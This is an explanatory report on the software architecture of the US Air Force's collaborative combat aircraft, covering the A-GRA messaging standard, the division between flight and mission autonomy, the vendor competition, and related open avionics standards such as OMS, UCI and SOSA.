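# Autonomy software for the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft: the government reference architecture and the division of control between pilot and machine

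## What collaborative combat aircraft are and who supplies their software

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies missions with crewed fighters under human direction. The US Air Force is buying its first production batch, Increment 1, from two manufacturers. It is buying the software that makes the jets' tactical decisions through a separate competition open to other companies. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), defines the messages between aircraft and software, so one company's software can run on another's jet.

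### What the aircraft are for

The Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because combat aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate. China has developed long-range missiles and air defences that make it harder for American aircraft to control contested airspace. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) discusses the programme in the context of both problems. A CCA adds sensors and weapons to a formation without adding a pilot, and its possible missions include air-to-air combat, strikes on ground targets, electronic warfare and reconnaissance. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, has suggested that CCA could help partly by confusing enemy aircraft.

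In a 2025 report to Congress, the Air Force described the new jets as enhancing crewed aircraft, not replacing them. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink went somewhat further in a September 2026 speech, saying that CCA would perform "many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today" (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026).

The Air Force plans to pair CCA with the F-47, a fighter still in development, and with the fifth-generation fighters already in service, the F-22 and F-35. F-22 pilots will be the first in the Air Force to direct CCA from the air, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026).

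Increment 1 consists of two aircraft, the General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance and the Anduril FQ-44A Fury (the prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A). General Atomics developed its jet from the XQ-67A, an experimental drone that favoured endurance over speed and manoeuvrability. Anduril acquired the Fury design when it bought Blue Force Technologies in 2023. The Air Force has aimed for a price of about $30 million each, roughly a third of the cost of an F-35, and officials say the programme is coming in below that price. It plans to field more than 150 CCA by the end of the decade, at least 500 by 2032 and about 1,000 in all. The total comes from a notional 2023 plan to pair two CCA with each of some 500 advanced fighters.

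### Four parts that have to work together

The Air Force divides a CCA into more parts than a jet and a computer pilot, and most of the arguments about the system are about where to divide it.

*Flight autonomy* is the aircraft maker's own safety-critical software. It keeps the aircraft flying, navigates and lands, whether or not the aircraft has a tactical task. Errors in it can destroy the aircraft. In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed at a company-owned airport in California. The company blamed an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, corrected the software and resumed flying about a month later, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*.

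*Mission autonomy* is the separately bought software that makes tactical decisions, such as how to patrol an area, search it or set up an attack. Brigadier General Jason Voorheis, then in charge of the Air Force's fighter programmes, called it the "brains" of the fleet, as Albon (2024) reported in *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*. The comparison is useful but slightly misleading, because a CCA can fly without this software, as both prototypes did in 2025.

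*Mission systems* are the sensors, radios, weapons, and computers that process sensor data. Another Air Force standard, the Agile Mission Suite reference architecture, covers how they connect inside the aircraft.

The *controller's station* is the equipment used by whoever is directing the CCA at a given moment, whether in a fighter cockpit or on the ground. The Air Force is developing a portable ground station, the Command and Control Enclave. In August 2026 it brought five vendors to Springfield, Ohio, to test prototypes in conditions like those of a temporary wartime base.

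In the U.S. Air Force's briefing slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft maker supplies the flight autonomy, a different provider supplies the mission autonomy, and both build to A-GRA. The aircraft maker then installs the provider's software in the aircraft. General Atomics and Anduril therefore each have to integrate code from firms that compete with them for software contracts, even though the mission autonomy is bought separately.

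### One sortie, part by part

To illustrate the division, suppose an F-22 and one CCA have to guard a stretch of airspace. The example is invented and simplified, but it uses the kinds of orders that pilots have given in tests. A controller on the ground starts the mission, and the CCA's flight autonomy software flies the aircraft from takeoff to a meeting point. The F-22 pilot takes over as controller there and orders a combat air patrol, a repeated circuit over an assigned area.

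The pilot gives the order but does not steer the CCA. The cockpit equipment turns the order into a message, and the radios send it to the CCA. The mission autonomy works out where to place the circuit, when to turn and where to point the radar. It passes flight instructions to the flight autonomy, which moves the control surfaces and throttle and keeps the aircraft within its safe limits.

When the CCA's radar picks up an unknown aircraft, the mission autonomy reports the contact to the pilot. Depending on how much freedom it has, it then either waits for instructions or starts moving the CCA into a better position. If the pilot authorises a shot, the mission autonomy brings the CCA to a launch point, and the mission systems pass target data to the missile and release it. The flight autonomy then flies the CCA home and lands it.

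The Air Force and its contractors have tried many of these steps, though often separately and with stand-ins. In a test that General Atomics announced in February 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an older company drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, to change its waypoints, fly combat air patrols and simulate engagements. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) noted that the details were undisclosed. By October an F-22 pilot was directing an actual CCA, Anduril's FQ-44A. Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026) described the pilot's commands as "high-level directives".

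The evidence on weapons is more limited. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, engineers had first checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out its operators' commands precisely. The target was digital, with no physical aircraft to hit, so the test is better evidence of the ability to release a missile on command than of the ability to find and track a real opponent. The U.S. Air Force also stressed that humans kept oversight of the weapon's release. The General Atomics jet has since launched an AIM-120 from its internal bay, as Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* on 2 December.

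### Why the Air Force drew the lines there

A reference architecture is a common template for a family of systems. It specifies which parts each system has and what passes between them, such as the messages between a tactical program and a jet, but leaves the internal design of each part to its builder. Because the government owns A-GRA, no single supplier controls the template.

That ownership matters because of vendor lock, which is dependence on one supplier because no one else can change or replace its product. If only the manufacturer can alter an aircraft's tactical software, the Air Force has to wait for the manufacturer to deliver new tactics and pay what it asks. The U.S. Air Force's February 2026 statement, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, presents A-GRA as a "universal standard for mission autonomy" that prevents vendor lock.

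Safety approval gives the Air Force another reason to keep flight and mission software apart. An airworthiness approval is a formal finding that an aircraft in a stated configuration is safe to fly, so whenever the software changes, someone has to decide whether the finding still holds. If mission autonomy is isolated from the functions that keep the aircraft in the air, a new way of patrolling should need much less re-examination than a new autopilot. The briefing slides list smaller airworthiness effects among A-GRA's benefits, but this is a design goal, not a test result. The mission software still sends the flight software instructions on where to go, so the barrier between them has to stop bad instructions as well as faults.

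### From unnamed suppliers to a competition

In April 2024 the Air Force announced that General Atomics and Anduril would build the Increment 1 prototypes. That July, Voorheis said that five companies were already working on the autonomy package, but declined to name them because of security concerns.

The YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025, and the YFQ-44A followed in late October. Anduril announced the YFQ-44A's flight on 31 October, by its count 556 days after development began (Cushman, 2025, *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*).

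Flights with separately bought software began in February 2026, though accounts from that month differ on whether Shield AI's software had flown yet. The Air Force named two mission autonomy vendors: Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the defence company RTX, and Shield AI, which makes an autonomy product called Hivemind. It said that both had started semi-autonomous flight testing, Collins on the General Atomics jet and Shield AI on Anduril's. But *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Shield AI expected the Hivemind flights "in the coming months" and Anduril expected them "very soon".

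The discrepancy was soon out of date. By 27 February, DroneXL (2026) had reported that Collins's software, Sidekick, had flown on the YFQ-42A and that Anduril had demonstrated changing mission software in flight. Still, most of what the public knows about CCA flights comes from the Air Force or its vendors, and in this case the Air Force's announcement was ahead of its vendors'.

Air Force personnel began to take over from company staff that spring. The service's Experimental Operations Unit, the squadron working out how to use CCA, prepared and controlled a series of YFQ-44A sorties from start to finish. The unit's commander said each sortie had "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" in control, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*.

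In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft, four months ahead of schedule. Its announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, named six companies eligible to sell it mission autonomy: Anduril, Collins Aerospace, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for the first round of competition. The Air Force intends to use that competition to pick a primary provider by summer 2027, whose mission autonomy will be standard on Increment 1.

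If Anduril wins the contest, its software becomes standard on its rival's jet as well as its own, but if it loses, its jet will normally fly with a competitor's tactics. Shield AI, which builds neither aircraft, has continued to fly its Hivemind software. In November 2026, Hivemind flew CCA in a multi-aircraft formation for the first time and carried out air combat tactics beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

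### The two disputes

The more technical of the programme's two main disputes is whether the Air Force should separate software from aircraft. The Air Force argues that separate competitions let it upgrade software continuously without re-engineering the jet, and switch suppliers if the first one disappoints. There is also a serious case for having one company design the whole system. The best way to set up an attack depends on how tightly the aircraft turns, how much fuel it has left and what its sensors can detect, and a single designer can adjust each element to suit the others. That company is also solely responsible when something fails. A shared interface can carry the order "patrol here" between any two products, but it cannot guarantee that the receiving software will patrol well. Production contracts are only months old, so it is too early to judge from service experience whether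 faster updates and lower prices make up for any performance lost through separation.

The other dispute is over how much the machine should decide for itself, and inconsistent terms confuse it. Air Force statements usually call CCA "semi-autonomous", while Meink's September speech referred to "autonomous fighters". Cushman's report uses "semi-autonomous" to describe how the YFQ-44A flew on its first flight. Pentagon policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon system more narrowly, as one that, once activated, engages only targets that a human operator has selected. An aircraft could fly an entire mission without human steering and still meet that definition if a person chose every target.

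The Air Force must decide which decisions to delegate to software. It could let software choose a patrol route, for example, without letting it choose a target. The Congressional Research Service says only that CCA will have "some level of autonomy", with humans involved, and that future versions may respond to changes in battle faster and more effectively than human operators. Speed is the strongest argument for delegation, especially when the human operator is also flying a fighter and may lose the radio link. It is also a reason for caution, because a pilot cannot correct a decision in time if the machine makes it faster than the pilot can follow.

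The choice of supplier also affects how control is divided between pilot and machine. When a pilot orders a patrol and leaves the details to the aircraft, the company that wrote the mission autonomy software has already decided much of how the aircraft will carry it out.

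## How the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture works

A-GRA defines the messages that pass between a CCA's mission autonomy, flight autonomy, mission systems and controller, but it supplies none of the tactics. Colonel David Liu, who heads the Air Force group responsible for the architecture, and Benjamin Noble, its chief engineer, describe it as a "platform agnostic messaging standard" in *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (2026).

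The aircraft maker and the autonomy company both build to the standard, so neither needs to know how the other's product works internally. Similarly, any web browser can request a page from any web server because both follow the same protocol. A shared standard doesn't ensure that either product performs well.

A standard of this kind has to settle the meaning of each message as well as its format. If a controller orders an altitude of 9,000, the standard must specify whether the number is in feet or metres and whether it is measured from sea level or from the ground. It must also specify what reply the sender should expect and what to do if none arrives. A-GRA's vocabulary draws on the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), a government-owned set of messages for commanding platforms, sensors and weapons. Open Arsenal's *open-arsenal/uci* (2026), on the Air Force's public portal for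 such standards, defines UCI's messages and patterns of interaction but lets each programme choose how to encode and transmit them.

### The four interfaces

The Air Force's briefings identify the parts that A-GRA connects and some of the kinds of message they exchange, but they do not specify which side of each link may refuse a command. Much of this can be inferred from which part has the information needed to judge the command.

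Mission autonomy sends instructions such as a route, altitude or speed to flight autonomy. To plan sensibly, it needs data from flight autonomy on the aircraft's position, fuel and condition. Flight autonomy must be able to reject an instruction because it holds the limits on what the aircraft can safely do.

Mission autonomy seems to start giving these instructions at different points in different flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, the mission software instructs the flight software to take off once a human has given the basic direction. But in a February 2026 test, the YFQ-44A took off and flew to a designated point before Shield AI's Hivemind became active, according to Anduril's account in the magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

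The link to the mission systems carries commands to sensors, such as an order for the radar to search a sector or stop transmitting, and returns contacts and equipment status. A radar may have to reject a command because the sector is outside its field of view or because it is performing a more urgent task. This link is where A-GRA connects to the Agile Mission Suite reference architecture (AMS GRA). Liu and Noble list compatibility with mission systems among A-GRA's benefits.

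A controller sends tasks, boundaries, plan changes and authorisations to the mission autonomy, and receives status reports and sensor contacts from it. The mission autonomy must be able to report that it cannot carry out an order, for instance because the aircraft does not have enough fuel. The controller must be able to refuse requests from the aircraft, such as one to leave its patrol area.

The Air Force wants controllers to see the same display whichever company built the aircraft, an aim that Liu and Noble call the "same pane of glass". Some evidence suggests that a common interface makes displays easier to replace. Colonel John Dayton, then in charge of the architecture group, said that swapping one human-machine interface for another had once taken four months and now took under five hours (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed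 separately, official says*). That was a laboratory result, and Dayton was describing his own group's work.

The Air Force has written GRACE, fighter cockpit software that loads and runs programs for directing uncrewed aircraft. It stays separate from the fighter's certified flight systems, and pilots will eventually use it through a touchscreen tablet. The Air Force Sustainment Center reported tests in which crewed fifth-generation aircraft in flight exchanged messages with one another and with ground equipment, but it did not mention a CCA taking part.

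Aircraft in a team can divide up their work by exchanging messages. Two CCA, for example, might share positions and contacts so that they do not both follow the same target. Liu and Noble mention "P2P" teaming, presumably peer-to-peer, but do not explain whether one CCA may give another an order. If it may, the receiving aircraft needs some way to check that a human controller has granted that authority.

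The sender also cannot be sure that a message sent over a radio link got through. An acknowledgement can mean that the order arrived, that the recipient has agreed to carry it out, or that the task is finished. A pilot who mistakes the first for the second may believe a CCA is covering an area when it has rejected the order to patrol it. Separate replies for each stage would remove the ambiguity, but each one takes up radio capacity and gives an enemy another transmission to detect. Liu and Noble list acknowledgements, authorisations and the frequency of status reports among the items to streamline for radio links, so this part of the standard was still changing in June 2026.

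### Levels, skills and changes of plan

A-GRA is both an engineering model and a set of documents. The model links each requirement to the interactions that satisfy it, so engineers who change one can find everything that depends on it.

Liu and Noble refer to three levels, L0, L1 and L2, without defining them. From their usage, the levels appear to describe how detailed the model is, running from general to specific. They report better traceability between L0 and L1, and they use L1 for interactions such as those between mission autonomy and a controller, and L2 for one particular skill. The levels probably don't indicate degrees of autonomy, as the car industry's numbered levels for self-driving do.

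The group has been making L1 more precise by adding "testable pre-conditions", which must hold before a command is valid. For example, a patrol order might require that the aircraft is airborne and that the sender currently has control of it. Vague conditions leave each company to make its own assumptions, and the differences may not appear until somebody connects the products. Spelling the conditions out in the standard should lead two companies' products to reject the same faulty order for the same reason.

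A *skill* is a packaged behaviour, such as flying a combat air patrol, that a controller or the mission software can call on. The order gives details such as the area and height, and the skill contains the method. A mission autonomy product can include software from more than one company. Liu and Noble's list of recent accomplishments includes a flight in which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft swapped skills supplied by two other firms, Applied Intuition and Accelint.

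Geozone management is the only skill that the briefing places at L2. A *geozone* is a region with a rule attached, such as an area that the aircraft must stay inside or avoid. Managing geozones presumably includes adding, changing and cancelling them during a flight. The vendor's software then has to work out how to comply. Shield AI advertises "rerouting around no-fly zones" as one of Hivemind's abilities, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

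If only the mission autonomy checks the boundary, an error in that software can carry the aircraft across it. A second check in the flight autonomy would catch the error, but both programs would then need the same up-to-date map. The briefing does not make clear which arrangement the CCA use.

Liu and Noble also list rapid mission plan updates and error handling as priorities for flight tests. A mission plan contains routes and tasks. When it is changed in flight, the controller and the aircraft have to use the same version, even if the radio link fails halfway through the update. The aircraft also needs a rule for handling tasks it has already started.

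Error handling covers what happens when a message, a sensor or the aircraft itself fails. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* described an agreement with the Air Force under which Merlin Labs, a developer of automated flight systems, would study fault detection, recovery and adaptation to changed missions. The aim was to make these capabilities common across military aircraft.

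### A patrol order, message by message

In the invented example below, a pilot orders a CCA to patrol an area that narrows to 4.2 kilometres at one end, between two geozones that the aircraft must not enter. The wording and numbers do not come from A-GRA's message list.

| Step | Sender and recipient | Message | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller to mission autonomy | Patrol this area at 250 metres per second and stay inside the boundary | Received |
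| 2 | Mission autonomy to flight autonomy | Fly this circuit, with a turn of 2,000 metres' radius at the narrow end | Rejected: the turn exceeds the load limit of 3 g |
| 3 | Mission autonomy to flight autonomy | Fly the same circuit, but slow to 230 metres per second for that turn | Accepted |
| 4 | Mission autonomy to controller | Patrol order accepted, with a lower speed at the narrow end | Received |
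| 5 | Mission autonomy to radar | Search the sector to the north | Accepted |
| 6 | Radar to mission autonomy | New contact: position, speed and heading, identity unknown | Received |
| 7 | Mission autonomy to controller | Unknown contact outside the boundary; request instructions | Stay on patrol and track the contact |
| 8 | Mission autonomy to radar | Track the contact | Accepted |

The rejection in step 2 follows from the physics of turning. In a level turn, the load on the aircraft, as a multiple of its weight, is

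n = √(1 + (v² / gr)²)

where v is the speed, r is the radius of the turn and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 250 metres per second and a radius of 2,000 metres, the load is about 3.3 times the aircraft's weight. The example assumes that with its present fuel and weapons the CCA may not exceed 3. Slowing to 230 metres per second brings the load down to about 2.9.

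A wider turn at the original speed would not have fit inside the area. At that speed, the tightest turn within the limit has a radius of about 2,250 metres, so the aircraft would need 4.5 kilometres to reverse course, and the area is only 4.2 kilometres wide at that end.

Only the flight autonomy had the load limit, and only the mission autonomy had the boundary and the purpose of the circuit, so neither program could have solved the problem alone. It would therefore be risky for flight autonomy to correct an unsafe instruction without reporting it. Flying the nearest safe turn would have protected the airframe but taken the aircraft into forbidden airspace.

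If flight autonomy includes the relevant limit when it rejects a turn, mission autonomy can calculate an acceptable turn instead of finding one by trial and error. Flight autonomy could also publish its limits in advance, but it would have to keep revising them as the aircraft burned fuel and released weapons.

In step 7, the mission autonomy software requests instructions because the contact lies outside the area that the pilot assigned. The message format does not require this request. The Air Force could allow the software to leave the area and investigate, and the messages would be much the same, except that the software would send a report instead of a request.

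The US Navy has tried a more demanding version of this task. Seapower's *Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a demonstration in which a virtual F/A-18 fighter directed real BQM-177A target drones to defend assigned patrol locations. When two simulated enemy aircraft moved towards those locations, the drones responded under autonomous control. NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation procurement command, said the event marked major progress in implementing the Navy's A-GRA interfaces, which implies that the work was not complete.

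### How flight software stays separate

In the example, the mission autonomy got a turn wrong and the flight autonomy caught the error. Isolation must also handle simpler failures, such as a mission program that crashes, freezes or floods the connection with messages.

Engineers usually contain such failures either by running the two programs on separate computers joined by a narrow connection, or by dividing one computer so that each program has its own fixed share of memory and processing time. In either case, a gateway between the programs should let through only messages of an expected kind. In its briefings, the Air Force claims strong isolation but does not specify which method the FQ-42A and FQ-44A use.

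A diagram in Louden's *A Systematic Approach to Digital Transformation* (2024) shows an Air Force plan for modernising older crewed aircraft. Flight and safety-critical processing stays on the aircraft's existing data connections, new mission equipment sits beside it in a "sidecar", and a component labelled "isolator" separates the two. A CCA has no older equipment to accommodate, so its makers could build in the separation from the start.

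Isolation also requires the aircraft to fly safely when its mission software has stopped, so the flight autonomy needs a default, such as circling or returning to base. On its February flight, the YFQ-44A stayed in the air while Anduril replaced Hivemind with its own Lattice software. This gives limited support for the principle, because a planned switch is much easier to handle than a sudden failure.

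A barrier of this sort cannot detect bad tactics. For example, a gentle, level turn towards an enemy missile battery breaks no flight limit. If the mission autonomy commands that turn, the flight autonomy will accept it unless a geozone covers the battery.

The Air Force's claims about what isolation achieves vary in strength. Liu and Noble promise "no airworthiness impacts" from updates under AMS GRA but only "reduced" impacts under A-GRA. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's announcement of the standards' public release, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, applies the stronger claim to both. The weaker claim fits A-GRA better, because mission autonomy still directs the aircraft's movements. The airworthiness authorities decide how much re-approval an update needs.

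### The reference implementation and the test harness

Because written standards leave room for interpretation, the Air Force maintains a reference implementation (A-GRI), which is working software built to A-GRA. A company can connect its product to the government's version before it tries a competitor's. If two companies read the same passage differently, they can compare their readings against the reference implementation.

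The software includes screens for planning, directing and reviewing missions. Liu and Noble report its use on General Atomics' Gray Eagle drone and on smaller drones called Eaglets, in a scenario that involved collecting electronic signals and recognising targets automatically. In a separate test, an MQ-20 Avenger switched between Hivemind and a government-owned program that complied with A-GRA. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) did not identify the government program, which may have been A-GRI.

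Companies check their products with a *test harness*, software that simulates everything the product normally connects to. To test mission autonomy, a harness can simulate the controller and the aircraft. For example, it can send a patrol order, reject the first turn the product requests, and check that the product responds with a valid message.

The A-GRA test harness once lagged behind revisions of the standard, so a product could presumably pass the tests without meeting the latest version. Liu and Noble report that the group has rebuilt the harness around the engineering model so that it now keeps up with the standard. In June 2026, the group's priorities still included making the reference implementation comply with A-GRA 6.0.

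Compliance with A-GRA may also mean different things in different programmes. The group has developed patterns that let each programme choose which L1 interactions it requires. This is sensible because a cargo drone doesn't need air combat messages. But two products could then both comply even if one doesn't send a message the other needs, so a buyer would have to ask which interaction tests each product had passed.

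Besides producing correct messages, mission autonomy vendors for Increment 1 must be able to fly both CCA in simulation, Shield AI's Ben Bradley told Air & Space Forces Magazine, even though the Air Force paired each vendor with only one aircraft for flight tests. Bradley said integrating Hivemind with a new aircraft takes weeks. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* advertises swaps between platforms "in hours rather than months". These figures may refer to different amounts of work, because loading compliant software is quicker than adapting it to an aircraft that turns and accelerates differently.

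### What the standard leaves to vendors

Like any reference architecture, A-GRA leaves internal design to the builders. For mission autonomy, that includes the decision algorithms and the training data.

One company could therefore write a patrol skill as fixed rules, while another could train a neural network on millions of simulated patrols. Both versions could accept the same order and return correctly formatted replies, yet fly quite different circuits. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that A-GRA sets a baseline, but that the competing products are not the same or completely equal.

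This freedom makes a competition worthwhile, since products would differ little if the standard dictated the tactics. It also makes the software's behavior harder to explain after a flight. A log of A-GRA messages can record that a CCA received an order at a certain time and turned north ten seconds later, but explaining the turn requires information from inside the vendor's program. Jensen wants pilots to be able to debrief the software through a large language model that gives reasons for what the aircraft did, a capability still in development in early 2026.

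### From closed consortium to public release

The idea of separating autonomy from the airframe predates the CCA programme. Skyborg, a set of experiments that the Air Force Research Laboratory was running by 2018, also used software independent of the aircraft. A-GRA has existed since at least 2024, according to Defense One (2026), and Louden still listed it as a "candidate" architecture in October 2024.

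A consortium that included the Air Force developed the standard. Mobility Engineering Technology reported that the consortium also produced reference code and a development kit, which autonomy companies use to build software with specific behaviours. Other firms joined later, including Merlin Labs and Reliable Robotics. Involving industry helps ensure that companies can build what the standard requires. It also gives participants early knowledge of the standard and some influence over it, which outsiders lack.

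Publication reduced that advantage. The Air Force announced the public release of A-GRA and AMS GRA on 28 July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). Liu and Noble had described the A-GRA release as consisting of the interface control document, which defines the messages in detail, and the test harness. With those two items, a company without an Air Force contract can write mission software and check its messages.

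The rest of the reference implementation was not on their list. Other material that a company would need for a complete combat system also remains restricted:

- **Weapons.** Open Arsenal's *Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA)* marks that standard as "not available at this time", along with two others that define how weapons connect to aircraft.
- **Ground systems.** Open Arsenal's *Terrestrial Government Reference Architecture (T-GRA)* carries the same notice for the standard covering mission planning and maintenance systems.
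- **Controlled documents.** The Air Force keeps these in a separate library. Air Force Materiel Command's *Architectures, Standards and Engineering Library (A.R.S.EN.L) ARSENL Access Instructions* require applicants to name a government sponsor, who must confirm that they qualify to receive export-controlled material.

A newcomer can therefore develop and test a patrol skill from public documents, but it needs a sponsor to work on the whole sequence from detecting a target to releasing a missile.

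### Weapons authority

The Air Force's briefings and its release announcement contain no rule on who may authorise a CCA to use a weapon. The nearest thing is the word "auths", evidently short for authorisations, in Liu and Noble's list of radio messages to streamline. They do not specify what the messages authorise.

A message that carries permission to fire does not by itself require the aircraft to wait for that permission. A rule requiring it would have to specify who may send the permission, how long it lasts, and whether it covers one target or every hostile aircraft in an area. The aircraft would also need a way to enforce the rule. If the mission autonomy enforces it, the safeguard depends on the same vendor software that is trying to fire. A separate check in the mission systems would block a missile release without valid permission even if the mission autonomy failed. The briefings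 do not establish which of these the CCA have, and the Air Force has not published the weapons standards that might.

Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons applies to the aircraft in any case, whatever messages its software uses.

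## The open avionics standards beneath the architecture

A-GRA lets mission autonomy order a radar to search a sector, but other standards specify how the radar connects to the aircraft's computers and how a missile receives its target data. Several of these standards are older than the CCA programme.

### What each standard covers

*Open Mission Systems* (OMS) divides an aircraft's mission equipment into units that the owner can replace separately. A unit can be hardware, such as an infrared sensor, or software, such as a program that recognises targets. OMS standardises the data that pass between units. Suppliers must document each product's external interfaces and the computing resources it needs, but can keep its internal design private, according to the Open Architecture Management Office's *OAM Brochure*.

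The Air Force office illustrates this with the example of engineers adding a target recognition program to an aircraft that already has an imaging radar, a video camera and an infrared tracker. They first recompile the program with the aircraft's *critical abstraction layer*, a library that handles the program's communication with everything else. The program then receives images and tracks from the sensors and sends out the targets it recognises. The engineers don't need to change the sensors, but they do need to change the operator's display and the software that monitors the equipment's health. The office therefore promises "Plug and Talk" but says that OMS does not guarantee plug and play.

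UCI supplies the command messages. It began as a standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)*. Liu and Noble list more than 20 aircraft and other systems that are adopting it, including the B-2 bomber, the F-47 and CCA. OMS uses UCI messages but also covers other exchanges, such as bulk data transfers, so a product that uses UCI does not automatically comply with OMS.

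*Big Iron* is a software framework for electronic warfare, which includes detecting and jamming enemy radars and radios. Its programs have to process signals in real time, and the margins can be tiny. Dimarogonas, Léveillé and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Command and Control Language Early System Engineering Study*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled an aircraft jamming a radio whose pulses last one millisecond. The jammer has to cover at least a third of each pulse. In the remaining time, the radio's signal has to reach the aircraft, the equipment has to respond, and the jamming has to reach the enemy receiver. If the aircraft is equally far from the transmitter and the receiver, the greatest distance at which jamming works is

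d = (c / 2) × ((1 − f)t − p − m)

where c is the speed of light, f is the share of the pulse to jam, t is the pulse length, p is the equipment's internal processing time and m is the time it takes to transfer and read messages between its parts. With no delays at all, the distance would be about 100 kilometres. Every 100 microseconds of message handling shortens it by 15 kilometres.

The RAND team judged standard interfaces to be high-risk in electronic warfare. A UCI message could reasonably specify which signals a jammer should attack, but the reaction to each pulse probably has to stay in specialised software. The team found that a few extra seconds of delay would probably not matter in ballistic missile defence, where an engagement takes minutes.

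The *Future Airborne Capability Environment* (FACE) standardises the services that avionics software can request from the computer it runs on, so a company can move a navigation program to another aircraft without rewriting most of it. The *Sensor Open Systems Architecture* (SOSA) also covers hardware. It defines the circuit cards, connectors and slots in sensor equipment, so one supplier's processing card can fit into another's chassis. Liu and Noble include SOSA, but not FACE, in their list of the Air Force's mission-systems standards. Their examples of work in progress include an F-16 electronic warfare update that uses a SOSA-aligned chassis.

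The Universal Armament Interface (UAI) standardizes the connection between an aircraft and its weapons. Without a common interface, engineers have to write new software for each combination of aircraft and weapon.

### How AMS GRA absorbed Open Mission Systems and Big Iron

OMS and Big Iron both applied to mission software, so a supplier could face two sets of rules for similar work. The Air Force decided to merge them into AMS GRA, which separates sensors, the computers that process their data, and the computers that run other mission software. This is meant to let any compliant program run on any compliant hardware. Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)* compares the result to a smartphone's app store.

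The Big Iron merger is further along. Engineers combined Big Iron's last version, 4.0, with AMS GRA 13.0 to produce AMS GRA 14.0, which came out in January 2026 with a guide for companies making the change. At a hackathon, industry partners ran Big Iron applications directly inside the new framework. The merger also renamed Big Iron's "app sets" as "skills", which in AMS GRA are groups of separately purchasable units that together provide a capability. In A-GRA, a skill is a behaviour such as flying a patrol.

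Accounts conflict on whether the merger of OMS into AMS GRA is complete. Open Arsenal describes OMS as already incorporated, and Smith reported in July that AMS GRA absorbs it. But in June Liu and Noble were still evaluating how OMS components should map onto AMS GRA's, and planned another hackathon to show an OMS subsystem working within an AMS GRA system. Their priorities for the next phase also included "tech debt" from the merger, meaning unfinished or makeshift work that engineers have to fix later. The published standard therefore probably contains OMS's main ideas but does not yet give every existing OMS product an easy way to comply.

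### The two architectures on one aircraft

A-GRA applies at the boundary of the mission autonomy software, and AMS GRA applies inside the mission systems. In the patrol example, the order for the radar to search north is an A-GRA message. AMS GRA covers how the order reaches the radar's software, which computer runs that software, and how the contacts come back.

The standards' different scopes mean that the Air Force would rely on a different one for each kind of upgrade:

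| Upgrade | Main standard | What should not need redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Mission autonomy from another company | A-GRA | Flight autonomy and sensors |
| A better program for finding targets in radar data | AMS GRA | The radar's antenna and the mission autonomy |
| A faster processing card for a sensor | SOSA | The chassis and its other cards |
| A new missile | UAI | Most of the aircraft's existing software |

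The right-hand column describes the intention, and real upgrades may affect more components. For example, a radar with twice the range could work with the old mission autonomy software, but the software might keep flying patrols suited to the old radar until its vendor revised it. Liu and Noble do not say whether the Increment 1 aircraft use SOSA or UAI.

### UCI's dialects

A-GRA and AMS GRA both draw on UCI, so its weaknesses affect them too. Liu and Noble acknowledge that UCI "lacks a common implementation". Programmes develop their own extensions, and their systems then need translators to exchange messages. Liu and Noble's diagram labels one of the versions "BUFF", the B-52 bomber's nickname.

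UCI's flexibility makes it likely that programmes will develop incompatible messages. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* advertises that programmes can adopt only the messages they need. Suppose two programmes both need to order a patrol at a set height above the ground, and UCI has no suitable field. One might add a field to an existing message, while the other writes a new message. Both would have followed UCI where it applies, but neither aircraft could read the other's order.

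If every pair of dialects needs its own two-way translator, n dialects require n(n − 1)/2 translators. Five dialects need 10, and 20 need 190. Each translator must also be revised whenever either of its dialects changes.

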